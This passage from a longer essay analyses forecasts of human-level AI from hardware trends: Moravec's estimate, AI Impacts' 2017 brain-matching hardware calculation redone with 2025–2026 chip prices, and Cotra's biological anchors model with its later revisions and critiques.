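Computing power per dollar also did not keep doubling every year. Epoch AI found that it doubled every 2.07 years for the graphics chips that machine-learning researchers typically use, and every 2.95 years for the top chips at any given time. From 1997's 119 MIPS per $1,000 to the 2025 card, it doubled about every 17 months on average. The forecast succeeded partly because Moravec had allowed more time than his own growth rate required.

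All this confirms a forecast about chips, but it doesn't test Moravec's estimate that matching a brain takes 10^14 operations a second. The price of that much computing would have fallen just as fast if the true figure were 10^12 or 10^18. Testing the estimate would require running software with the full range of human behaviour on a machine that performs 10^14 operations a second.

Supercomputers had reached the figure much earlier. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L could perform 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, more than Moravec's estimate, and that general AI seemed not to have had a dramatic breakthrough in recent years. This is some evidence against the idea that machines will match human behaviour once their hardware is powerful enough, but it isn't strong, because AI researchers rarely had access to such machines.

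Moravec had reasons to expect the two to arrive together. By his account, AI researchers were stuck with computers of about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 because their budgets shrank as fast as prices did. Once their computing power began to double every year, robots that had struggled to cross a room were soon driving across the country. Hanson asked whether progress in much of AI depended more on how much programs knew than on how fast they ran. Another commenter, Włodzisław Duch, called speed just one necessary condition. Moravec still thought computing power determined the pace of progress, but he conceded that if a few researchers suddenly received 100 trillion operations a second, his estimate for one brain, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore".

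AI improved enormously in the 2020s, in large part because of more computing. But developers trained the leading systems on far more hardware than one $2,000 card. Moravec had expected something similar, with factories training software on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's and then copying it into each robot. His $1,000 covers the hardware that runs the finished software but excludes the cost of producing it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computing used to train frontier language models has been growing fivefold each year, much faster than computing per dollar.

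In 2025 Epoch AI reported that the performance of the best AI models becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. The owner of a graphics card can therefore download software that does things no software could do on the card when it was new, even though the card is no faster.

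## AI Impacts' 2017 calculation of when hardware matches the brain

In December 2017 AI Impacts estimated when computing hardware would match a human brain at the same cost. A simple version of the calculation gave a range from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future. After a more careful version, AI Impacts put a 30% chance on such hardware already existing, 45% on it arriving between then and 2040, and 25% on it arriving later. It said it was not confident about these estimates.

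The calculation needs three quantities: the computing per dollar that would match a brain, the computing per dollar that hardware already offers, and the yearly rate of improvement. The first is the hardest to estimate, because nobody knows how many operations a brain performs.

### Counting the brain's messages

AI Impacts rated the brain by counting the signals that pass between neurons, whereas Moravec had rated it by the software that could replace a piece of it. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses a supercomputer benchmark that measures traversed edges per second (TEPS). The benchmark gives a computer an enormous random graph, which is a set of points joined by lines called edges, and times how long the computer takes to search it by following every edge. The points are stored in different parts of the machine, so the score depends mostly on how fast the machine can move information,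 and much less on its arithmetic speed.

A brain cannot run the benchmark, but it is also a network. Its neurons are the points, its synapses are the edges, and a signal crosses a neuron's synapses each time the neuron fires. AI Impacts therefore multiplied the number of synapses by the average firing rate:

(1.8 to 3.2) × 10^14 synapses × (0.1 to 2) signals a second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

That is 18 to 640 trillion signals a second. Most of the spread comes from the firing rate, which is uncertain by a factor of 20.

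AI Impacts measured communication for two main reasons. First, signals between neurons are fairly easy to count, while the number of "operations" in a neuron depends on how the brain represents its computations, which nobody knows in detail. Second, communication may be the brain's bottleneck, as it often is in large computers. AI Impacts estimated that the brain uses at least 10% of its energy on communication.

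The method leaves out communication inside a neuron and counts one signal as one traversed edge. It also doesn't adjust for differences between the brain's network and the benchmark graphs. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with several thousand connections each, while the largest benchmark graphs had 2 × 10^12 points with about 32 connections each. AI Impacts expected this to make little difference, since search time depends mainly on the total number of edges.

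By this measure, hardware may have matched the brain at any cost by 2014, when the fastest machine on the benchmark, the Sequoia supercomputer, reached 23 trillion TEPS, just inside the bottom of the brain's range. Matching the brain at human cost was further off. AI Impacts calculated that communication equal to the brain's would cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour at 2015 prices. It guessed that the price was falling tenfold every four years and so would reach $100 an hour in about seven to thirteen years, between 2022 and 2028. Even at the bottom of the brain's range, the cost condition postponed the date by about eight years.

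The 2017 calculation uses floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), so AI Impacts had to convert its brain estimate from TEPS. *Brain performance in FLOPS* (2015) uses a comparison of eight supercomputers, which typically achieved 1.7 to 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. If the brain has the same ratio, it performs about 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts had not investigated whether brains have a similar ratio.

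### The first prices, in 2015

AI Impacts had already tried to use other people's estimates to price hardware that matches the brain. Grace (2015) assumed that one FLOP/s of computing cost about $10^-13 per hour and that this price would fall tenfold every four years. It compared the cost of the hardware with that of a person at $100 an hour.

| Estimate of the brain | FLOP/s | Cost per hour in 2015 | Year the cost reaches $100 |
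|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, converted from MIPS | 3 × 10^13 | $3 | 2009 |
| The inventor Ray Kurzweil | 10^16 | $1,000 | 2019 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom: signals between neurons | 10^18 | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom: electrical activity within neurons | 10^22 | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom: the chemistry of the cells | 10^25 | $1 trillion | 2055 |

Much of the 46-year spread in the dates comes from differences in what the computer has to do. Moravec's figure is for software that does the brain's job, while Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 what it would take to emulate a brain at increasing levels of detail. Neither of AI Impacts' definitions requires a machine to copy a cell's chemistry, so the bottom row matters only if no simpler method can produce human behaviour.

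Grace also thought Moravec's price limit of $1,000 was too low. Grace calculated that a machine "brain" at that price, doing 40 hours of useful work a week for a few years, would cost $0.16 an hour and could earn at least several hundred times that. Grace was therefore sure that someone would build one by the time the price fell to $1 million. Raising the limit to $1 million makes Moravec's date a bit over a decade earlier.

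The hardware price was doubtful. AI Impacts' *2015 FLOPS prices* (2018) reported that the group had found nothing cheaper than about $3 per billion FLOP/s in 2015, but that later records showed prices below $1 as early as 2008. The group had not resolved the discrepancy.

### The calculation step by step

1. **The budget.** AI Impacts took a human to earn "very roughly" $100 an hour and hardware to last about three years. Three years contain 26,280 hours, so hardware that costs as much as a person may cost $2.6 million.
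2. **What would match a brain (H).** Dividing 1 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s by $2.6 million gives 0.4 to 13 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar.
3. **What hardware offered in 2017 (C).** Cheap hardware provided 0.3 to 30 × 10^9 FLOP/s per dollar.
4. **Yearly improvement (R).** Computing per dollar grew by a factor of 1.16 to 1.78 a year.
5. **The wait (T).** The threshold arrives when C × R^T = H, so T = log_R(H / C).

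The budget counts every hour of the three years, including nights and weekends. A machine that worked only 40 hours a week would be worth about $620,000, which would delay the date by 2.5 years at the fast rate of improvement and by almost ten years at the slow one.

The values of C come from AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* (2015), which the group had updated by November 2017. The best price, $0.03 per billion FLOP/s, was for graphics chips (GPUs). It was based on manufacturers' published theoretical speeds, which AI Impacts thought were anywhere from somewhat optimistic to ten times too high. The worst price, $3 per billion FLOP/s, was for top supercomputers and matched AI Impacts' 2015 estimate for GPUs. The GPU prices excluded the rest of the computer and the electricity.

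AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) found that the best GPUs had recently been getting ten times cheaper every 10 to 16 years. The 16-year rate corresponds to R = 1.16. Over the previous 25 years, computing had become ten times cheaper every four years, which corresponds to R = 1.78.

AI Impacts reported the two most extreme answers, both of which use the slow rate. The table adds the fast rate and a middle case, which uses the geometric mean of each range for H and C. Dates count from the end of 2017.

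| | R = 1.16 | R = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest H, highest C | −14 years (2004) | −3.5 years (2014) |
| Middle H and C | 14 years (2031) | 3.5 years (2021) |
| Highest H, lowest C | 41 years (2058) | 10.5 years (2028) |

At the fast rate, the late end of the range falls from 41 years to about ten. Slow improvement widens the range in both directions, because if hardware has already passed the threshold, slower progress puts that date further in the past.

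Hardware prices were a larger source of uncertainty than the brain. AI Impacts' figures for the price of hardware that anyone could buy in 2017 differ by a factor of 100, which shifts the forecast by 31 years at the slow rate. Its figures for H differ by a factor of about 32, which shifts the forecast by 23 years at the same rate.

### What the 60% and 40% weights do

The quantities are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once, so AI Impacts repeated the calculation with a probability distribution for each. The narrower estimates of human-level hardware given above produced a range of −14 to 22 years, and a very wide set produced −31 to 99 years. AI Impacts then weighted the narrower estimates 60% and the wider ones 40%, but didn't explain why it chose those weights.

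AI Impacts reports that its calculations gave a chance of around 20–40% that human-level hardware already existed. The weighted average is 32% if the narrower estimates gave 40% and the wider ones 20%, or 28% if it was the other way round, and both round to the published 30%. Any choice of weights would give an answer between 20% and 40%, and moving ten points of weight from one set of estimates to the other changes the answer by only two points.

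The chance of a late arrival is much more sensitive. We can estimate how much by treating each range as the middle 90% of a bell curve. With AI Impacts' weights, this gives 29%, 44% and 27%, within two percentage points of the published figures.

| Weight on narrower / wider | Reached by 2017 | 2018–2040 | After 2040 | After 2067 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 36% | 60% | 4% | 0% |
| 60 / 40 | 29% | 44% | 27% | 14% |
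| 40 / 60 | 26% | 36% | 38% | 21% |
| 0 / 100 | 19% | 20% | 61% | 34% |

The last column is part of the one before it. Almost all of the published 25% chance of arrival after 2040 comes from the wider estimates. That chance would be about 4% based on the narrower estimates alone and above 50% based on the wider ones alone.

The wider estimates also make it less likely that the hardware already existed in 2017, even though they include much earlier dates. They extend the range by 17 years at the early end and 77 years at the late end, which moves its midpoint from 2021 to 2051.

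### A wage or an electricity bill

AI Impacts defined human-level hardware as costing no more than "running a human brain", but it used a wage of $100 an hour as that cost. A wage covers food, housing and whatever else the worker can bargain for. If running a brain means supplying it with energy, about 20 watts, it costs $0.004 an hour at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, which is 25,000 times less than the wage.

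| Cost of a brain | Per hour | Hardware budget for three years | T at R = 1.16 | T at R = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | $100 | $2.6 million | −14 to 41 years | −3.5 to 10.5 years |
| Electricity | $0.004 | $105 | 55 to 109 years | 14 to 28 years |

Reading one phrase in the definition differently adds 68 years at the slow rate, which is more than the width of the original range, and 18 years at the fast rate.

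The second row compares the price of buying a computer with the cost of the energy a brain uses. Comparing the energy each uses is fairer. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the physical limits of computation, estimates that a GPU uses about 300 watts for roughly the computing that a brain does on 10, which makes the gap a factor of 30 rather than 25,000. The essay also points out that a GPU from 2021 has less than a thousandth of the working memory that a brain-sized network needs. Holding such a network would take about 1,000 GPUs. Together they could run 1,000 copies of it at once, but they would use far more energy per copy because they would have to keep moving data.

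For questions about jobs, the wage is the right basis, and the machine's electricity matters little. A commenter on *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* argued that a computer using 10,000 times as much power as a brain would still cost less in electricity than the local minimum wage. With the figures above, its electricity would cost $40 an hour, which is more than many minimum wages but well below AI Impacts' $100. Electricity would reach $100 an hour at 25,000 times the brain's power.

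A wage is also a problematic standard, because wages differ between workers and can change. For a worker paid $10 an hour, the hardware has to be ten times cheaper, which takes another four years at the fast rate and 15.5 at the slow one. If competition from machines drove wages down, hardware could get cheaper every year without getting much closer to the threshold.

### The calculation with 2026 prices

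Repeating the calculation today requires choosing how precise the arithmetic must be, a choice that mattered less in 2017. Computers can work faster if they store each number in fewer bits. AI Impacts used prices for 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also uses 32 bits, to keep old and new chips comparable, but notes that newer chips are often faster in less precise formats. AI developers use these formats heavily, so the main calculation here uses 16 bits.

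Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations a second, a unit that multiplies the number of operations by the bits in each. At 16 bits per operation, that is 8.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar, about three times AI Impacts' best price for 2017 and almost 300 times its worst. Computing per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, so R = 1.49, which is between AI Impacts' two rates. Epoch AI still listed the 49% figure in November 2026. But computing per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

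With AI Impacts' brain estimate and the $100 wage left as they were,

T = log_1.49(0.4 / 8.8) to log_1.49(13 / 8.8) = −7.7 to 1 year,

counting from the end of 2025. Hardware therefore reached human cost in 2018 if the brain is at the bottom of AI Impacts' range, and is reaching it about now if the brain is at the top. Epoch AI's margin of error for the trend, 36% to 66% a year, moves the late end by only a few months.

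Other assumptions move the dates further:

| Assumption | FLOP/s per dollar | Human-level hardware arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Average AI chip, 16-bit | 8.8 × 10^10 | 2018 to 2026 |
| Average AI chip, 8-bit | 17.5 × 10^10 | 2016 to 2025 |
| Whole system at twice the chip price, 16-bit | 4.4 × 10^10 | 2019 to 2028 |
| Consumer graphics card, 32-bit | 5.2 × 10^10 | 2018 to 2027 |
| Average AI chip, 16-bit, paid from the brain's electricity bill | 8.8 × 10^10 | 2043 to 2052 |

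The $1,999 consumer card, which roughly bore out Moravec's forecast, is the closest match to the hardware that AI Impacts priced in 2017. It offers less than twice as much 32-bit computing per dollar as the best price in that estimate. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* found no GPU that beat the 2017 price. That price may have been too low, but much of the recent improvement still seems to have come from less precise arithmetic. Whether this improvement brings hardware closer to the brain depends on how much precision a brain needs. *Brain Efficiency* argues for about 8 bits at the more precise synapses, and a reader of AI Impacts' TEPS page suggested something similar. If they are right, the 16-bit and 32-bit figures both understate how close hardware is to the brain.

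The third row doubles the price because chips are now only about half the cost of a large AI computer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485 percent*, the bank Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to charge $55,000 for each of its new Rubin GPUs, and a full rack to cost about $7.8 million. Nvidia puts 72 GPUs in a rack, so they account for just under $4 million of that. Zafar reports in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* that Bernstein, another bank, expects a rack to cost $9.1 million as memory gets more expensive. In 2015, AI Impacts found that a complete server cost only 36% more than its processors.

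Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, report that early samples of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks delivered five times the performance per dollar of its GB200 racks when running DeepSeek R1, a language model. By Epoch AI's figures, a GB200 chip provides about 6.7 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar at 16 bits. Halving that to allow for the rest of the system, then multiplying by five, gives about 17 × 10^10. This is a rough estimate from one model on pre-release hardware, but it suggests that the newest machines of 2026 exceed even the top of AI Impacts' range for the brain.

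### The result in the brain's own units

All of these dates depend on the conversion from signals to FLOP/s, which AI Impacts based on supercomputers from about 2015. A recent benchmark run avoids that conversion. Nvidia used 8,192 of its H100 chips to reach 410 trillion TEPS, the top result on the November 2025 list from Graph 500, which runs the benchmark. At Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000 each, the chips would cost $213 million, or about $8,100 an hour over three years. At that rate, matching the brain's 18 to 640 trillion TEPS would cost $360 to $12,700 an hour.

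At the end of 2025, hardware that matched even the low end of the range for the brain's communication still cost more than $100 an hour. AI Impacts had expected it to reach that price in about 2022. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* gives a 2015 price of $11,000 per billion TEPS. The chips in Nvidia's run cost about $520 per billion TEPS, which implies a tenfold fall roughly every eight years instead of every four. If that continues, the price of matching the brain's communication will reach $100 an hour between 2030 and 2042. At Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year, the range is 2029 to 2038.

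Both calculations start from the same estimate of the brain but give different results because chip designers have increased arithmetic speed much faster than communication speed. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits but reached only about 50 billion TEPS in this run, so its ratio of TEPS to FLOP/s is about 35 times lower than in the machines AI Impacts used. Part of the gap is due to precision, since supercomputer rankings have traditionally used 64-bit arithmetic. Converting with the new ratio would raise the brain's rating to between 36 and 1,300 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The rating's dependence on chip design is a weakness similar to that of Moravec's rating, which depended on how well programmers wrote their code.

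The TEPS price is also rough. Nvidia was trying to set a record, not to minimize cost, and the $213 million excludes the network that connects the chips. But it is closer to what AI Impacts measured in the brain, so it is the better test of whether hardware could run something that works like a brain. The FLOP/s price may be a better guide to current AI, because language models rely on dense, regular arithmetic, which suits these chips far better than searching a random graph does.

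The result is different again for memory. AI Impacts estimated in 2015 that enough storage to match a brain cost $300 to $3,000, or a few cents an hour at most. The estimate was for slower secondary storage, such as disks, not the fast working memory that *Brain Efficiency* found lacking in GPUs.

### Why the hardware date is not the AI date

Because better software can make up for worse hardware, and the reverse, human-level AI need not arrive when human-level hardware does. Suppose that the best software needs s times as much computing as a brain to do the same things. Hardware must then offer s times as much computing per dollar before the machine is as cheap as a person, and the wait becomes

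log_R(sH / C) = T + log_R(s).

AI Impacts uses "human-level software" to mean software as efficient as the brain (s = 1). At R = 1.49, software 1,000 times less efficient than the brain delays human-level AI by 17 years, and software 1,000 times more efficient brings it forward by the same amount. Neither case changes the date of human-level hardware.

Grace described two extreme possibilities in 2015. The brain might use simple methods, in which case someone with enough hardware could soon build something about as good after a little experimentation. Or it might depend on "big algorithmic secrets", and replacing them with brute force would take unimaginable amounts of hardware. Grace thought the truth was probably somewhere in between, which would make the arrival of human-level hardware an unusually likely time for human-level AI, though not a certain one.

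Gundlach and colleagues later measured a 5- to 10-fold yearly fall in benchmark prices. If hardware accounts for a factor of 1.49 in that fall, better algorithms and economic forces together account for a factor of 3.4 to 6.7. The prices are for particular tests, so they don't show that software for everything a person does is improving as fast, but they do suggest that s can change more in a year than hardware does.

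AI Impacts reasoned that if hardware mattered much more than software, human-level AI should arrive at about the same time as human-level hardware. It estimated a 30% chance that the hardware already existed in 2017, when human-level AI clearly did not, and took this as some evidence that hardware matters less than that. The new prices strengthen this argument only if the brain is near the bottom of AI Impacts' range and arithmetic is the right thing to count. Then affordable hardware arrived in 2018, when the best AI systems still could not do most of what people do, so they must have lacked the software. If the brain is near the top of the range, or communication is the right thing to count, affordable hardware is arriving only now or is still years away, and the AI of 2018 is not evidence of how much software matters.

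## The biological anchors report: software efficiency as an adjustable number

AI Impacts estimated when hardware would match the brain, but not how much computing the software of the first human-level AI would need. In a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, assumed that a capable enough system would need about ten times as much computing as a human brain to run. From this she estimated how much computing it would take to train the system, and when a developer could afford to. Her median year was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She released the draft in a post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, where she warned that many of its numbers might still change.

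### A target defined by impact

Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), she defined this more precisely as making the economy grow ten times as fast, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. This defines AI by its economic effect rather than by its behaviour or efficiency. A system with gaps in its skills could qualify if it were superhuman at other things, while a machine that could do everything a person does but cost ten billion dollars a year to run probably would not.

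Nobody can calculate an economic impact directly from a quantity of computing, so Cotra instead asked when a developer could afford to train a single model that would transform the economy once many copies of it were at work. To judge how capable the model had to be, she imagined a "virtual human" that does remote work about as well, as cheaply and as quickly as a human worker. This is an efficiency definition, with money and time as the resources. Cotra thought a virtual human would be enough to transform the economy, but that something slightly less capable might also be enough.

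### Carlsmith's figure for the brain

She started from her colleague Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. One was Moravec's, which scales up from software that does the job of a piece of the brain. Another was AI Impacts' method of measuring communication. A third used the brain's energy supply and the physical minimum energy for erasing a bit to set an upper limit.

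The remaining method, which produced his main range, multiplies the number of signals in the brain by the operations needed to imitate the effect of each. Carlsmith estimated that 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross the brain's synapses each second. If each takes 1 to 100 operations to imitate, matching the brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, he considered it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software, which he thought might be very hard to create. His central figure is a tenth of the lowest one in AI Impacts' range.

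The usual objection is that the brain is so impressive that it must be doing more than this. Cotra told Filan that the brain has about a thousand synapses for every neuron, so hidden processing inside neurons would change the total only if each neuron did over a thousand times as much work as a synapse. Carlsmith had looked for such processing and found most candidates implausible. Others think Carlsmith's figure is too high. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* treats 10^14 FLOP/s, about what one gaming graphics card provides, as a very conservative upper bound. A reader objected that few of the brain's synapses are active at any moment, and that graphics chips handle such sparse work badly.

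### Where the factor of ten comes from

Cotra reached her factor of ten by making two adjustments. She subtracted one order of magnitude because a transformative model need not do everything a brain does. Then she added about two because engineers' designs tend to be worse than evolution's. Eyes are smaller than cameras, capture more detail and take far less energy to make. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves, but they are much more expensive to manufacture. Together, the adjustments gave a model that needs 10^16 FLOP/s.

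In the AI Impacts calculation, s is the computing the software needs divided by the computing the brain does. In that notation, Cotra set s to 10. Her reasoning implies that the software is 100 times less efficient than the brain but does a job a tenth as demanding. Someone who agreed with her about efficiency but wanted a date for AI that does everything a brain does should therefore set s to 100.

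### From running a model to training it

The model's size affects the date mainly through the cost of training. For her main estimates, Cotra multiplied three quantities:

training computation = F × D × h.

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. A person reads three or four words in that time. D is the number of data points the model must learn from. The horizon, h, is how many subjective seconds pass before the trainer can tell whether the model has done well. It is under a second for guessing the next word, ten minutes for a short game of StarCraft and perhaps an hour for a hard mathematics problem.

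F is 10^16. A commenter on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, a later post by Cotra, gives her median for D as 22 trillion. With a horizon of one second, training would take about 2 × 10^29 operations. But Cotra did not know the right horizon, and considered values from one second to a billion seconds. She divided these into three "anchors", then added three more based on biology. The table gives her median for each, with both figures where accounts of the draft differ.

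| Anchor | Assumption | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 |
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 to 10^32 |
| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 to 3 × 10^33 |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 to 10^38 |
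| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 |

The lifetime anchor shows how much these numbers depend on judgement. At 10^15 operations a second, a brain's computation over about a billion seconds would total 10^24 operations. Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher, partly because machine-learning models had always needed more training than people to learn a task.

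According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra gave 65% of the weight to the three horizon anchors, including 30% to the medium one. She gave 10% each to the genome and evolution anchors, 5% to the lifetime anchor, and the last 10% to the possibility that every anchor was too low. Cotra found that weighting the anchors equally, or using only the horizon anchors, gave much the same median. The weights had more effect on the chance of a very early date.

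### What one order of magnitude does to the date

Cotra then projected that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, until they reached a limit that differed between anchors. With these projections, her model gave an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

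If the model has to be 100 times the size of a brain instead of ten times, each training step takes ten times as much computation. A bigger model also needs more data, and Cotra assumed that data grows with the 0.8 power of size. The training computation therefore rises by a factor of 10 × 10^0.8, or about 63. The time needed to make up that increase depends on which trends continue. The table uses Cotra's medium-horizon figure for algorithmic progress, which halves the computation needed every two years.

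| Trends still running | Yearly growth in what a developer can train | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Prices, spending and algorithms | 2.6-fold | 4.3 years |
| Prices and algorithms | 1.9-fold | 6.6 years |
| Prices only | 1.3-fold | 15 years |

An error in the efficiency assumption therefore matters more the later the date. For the medium horizon, Cotra capped algorithmic improvement at a thousandfold, which a two-year halving time would reach in 20 years. By her median year of 2052, most of the growth would have to come from cheaper chips. Findings published in 2022 that data should grow in proportion to model size would also make the delays slightly longer, by raising the factor of 63 to 100.

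The horizon has a larger effect than the efficiency assumption. Moving from the medium horizon to the short one cuts the computation by a factor of 300 to 3,000, which brings the date forward by six to eight years even at the fastest rate in the table.

Changing the economic inputs can move the date even further. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute kept Cotra's figures for the brain and the anchors, but replaced her trends with those that experienced forecasters predicted in a 2022 tournament. This gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, whereas Cotra's own inputs had given 46% by 2050.

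### Cheap to run, expensive to train

The developer pays for training once, but running the model costs money for every hour that each copy works. AI Impacts' two thresholds concern running costs and Cotra's date concerns the training cost, which on her assumptions differ greatly.

Cotra's reference chip was Nvidia's V100, which she priced at about $1 an hour to rent. Its rated speed is 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 80 of them provide 10^16 FLOP/s for $80 an hour. Real programs rarely reach the rated speed, and at a third of that speed the price would be $240 an hour. Either way, a transformative model would have cost roughly as much to run in 2020 as the $100-an-hour worker in AI Impacts' calculation. But Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Cotra's method, put the cost of training one at around a million trillion dollars if each practice attempt took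 days, weeks or months.

By 2052, with prices halving every 2.5 years, running the model would cost about a cent an hour. A developer who could train it would also have the hardware to use it widely. With the thousandfold improvement in algorithms, the medium-horizon anchor falls to 3 × 10^31 operations. Computers that can perform that many operations in a year can run about 100 million copies of the model at once. If training cost $300 billion, roughly 1% of US GDP today, the training cost per copy would be $3,000.

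In Cotra's model, the behavioural date (human-level at any cost) and the efficiency date (human-level at human cost) coincide, because the first machine is already far cheaper to run than a person. AI Impacts imagined a first machine that might be extremely expensive to run and would get cheaper over the following years. In Cotra's model the delay comes before both dates, until developers can afford the training. Raising s from 10 to 100 would make the machine ten times as expensive to run, but at a cent an hour this hardly matters.

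### Cotra's revisions

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2050. Her main reasons were that she had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative, she now thought training with short horizons might be enough, and AI had progressed surprisingly fast. The first reason is a change of definition, so part of the ten-year shift does not reflect a new belief about how quickly AI was improving.

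The largest error in the 2020 forecast was its estimate of how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers could not optimise for it directly. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other major one. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compared her assumptions with later data. Algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year, while she had expected them to improve by about 30%. Together with growth in computing, this had increased the effective computation used in training 10.7-fold a year. A successor to Cotra's model gave a date of 2030 when its inputs were updated to match these data.

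At that pace, making up a factor of 63 takes less than two years. Making the efficiency assumption worse by an order of magnitude could delay the forecast date by 15 years in Cotra's 2050s, but in the 2020s it has added very little delay.

Other forecasts of this type have changed too. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that models based on computing trends now centre on the 2030s. Cotra, who has since joined METR, published software-engineering forecasts in January 2026. Within weeks she found them much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026).

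### Does the brain's computation tell us anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imaginary dialogues that begins with Moravec. He argued that the amount of computation a brain performs is a fact about one design and a poor guide to what a different design needs. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought the computation AGI takes depends on how well its builders understand what they are doing, and he expected someone to find a method that needed far less of it before Cotra's brute-force one became affordable.

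One defence is that the estimate is a soft upper bound, meaning that brute force will work by about the estimated date if nobody finds anything better. Yudkowsky anticipated this defence and argued that a distribution centred on 2050 is too late if methods that need less computation are likely to come first. The estimate is not an upper bound either if builders' ignorance raises the computation needed by more than the one order of magnitude that Cotra allowed.

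Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made. She had estimated when one route would become affordable, without claiming that developers would take it. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out, but still found the method useful for setting limits on timelines. He had already written that Cotra's dates seemed more likely to be too late than too early.

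Yudkowsky was right that nothing about the brain fixes the value of s. Cotra's factor of ten rests on comparisons with cameras and solar panels, and a factor of 1 or 1,000 would have been about as easy to defend. If algorithms have improved threefold each year, the computation needed for a given result has also fallen several hundredfold since 2020, while the brain has stayed the same. But these gains have so far come from steady improvements to deep learning, and Alexander found no shift by early 2026 as large as Yudkowsky seemed to have in mind. Cotra's model included steady improvement but used the wrong number for it, which is a smaller fault than the one Yudkowsky alleged.

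### Comparison with the models of 2025 and 2026

Developers rarely disclose how much computation their best models took to train, so any comparison is approximate. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train in 2020. Alexander used a growth rate of 3.6-fold a year for the largest training runs, and Epoch AI's rate for language models is fivefold a year. Starting from GPT-3, those rates imply that the largest runs would have reached 2 × 10^26 to 10^27 operations in 2025 and 7 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^27 in 2026.

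Adjusted for better algorithms, the 2026 figure is equivalent to about 5 × 10^29 operations using 2020 methods. That is well past the lifetime anchor, yet the economy is not doubling every two and a half years, so Cotra seems to have been right to give that anchor little weight. If effective computation kept growing 10.7-fold a year, training would reach the short-horizon anchor in 2027 or 2028 and the medium-horizon anchor in about 2031.

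Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers set in training) for each token. If a frontier model uses a trillion parameters for every token, and a subjective second covers three or four words, or about five tokens, the model performs about 10^13 operations per subjective second. This is a hundredth of Carlsmith's central figure for the brain and a thousandth of what Cotra assumed. Even a model with ten trillion parameters would need only a tenth of Carlsmith's figure.

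By early 2026 such models could complete many software tasks that take a skilled person hours. For work of this kind, s may be closer to 0.01 than to 10. That estimate could be too low, because the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s also covers sight, movement and other things a language model does not do. A model may also write 100 times as many words as a person would think while solving the same problem, which would cancel a hundredfold advantage. These models are not a direct test of Cotra's assumption either, because they have not transformed the economy, and a model that could might have to be much larger.

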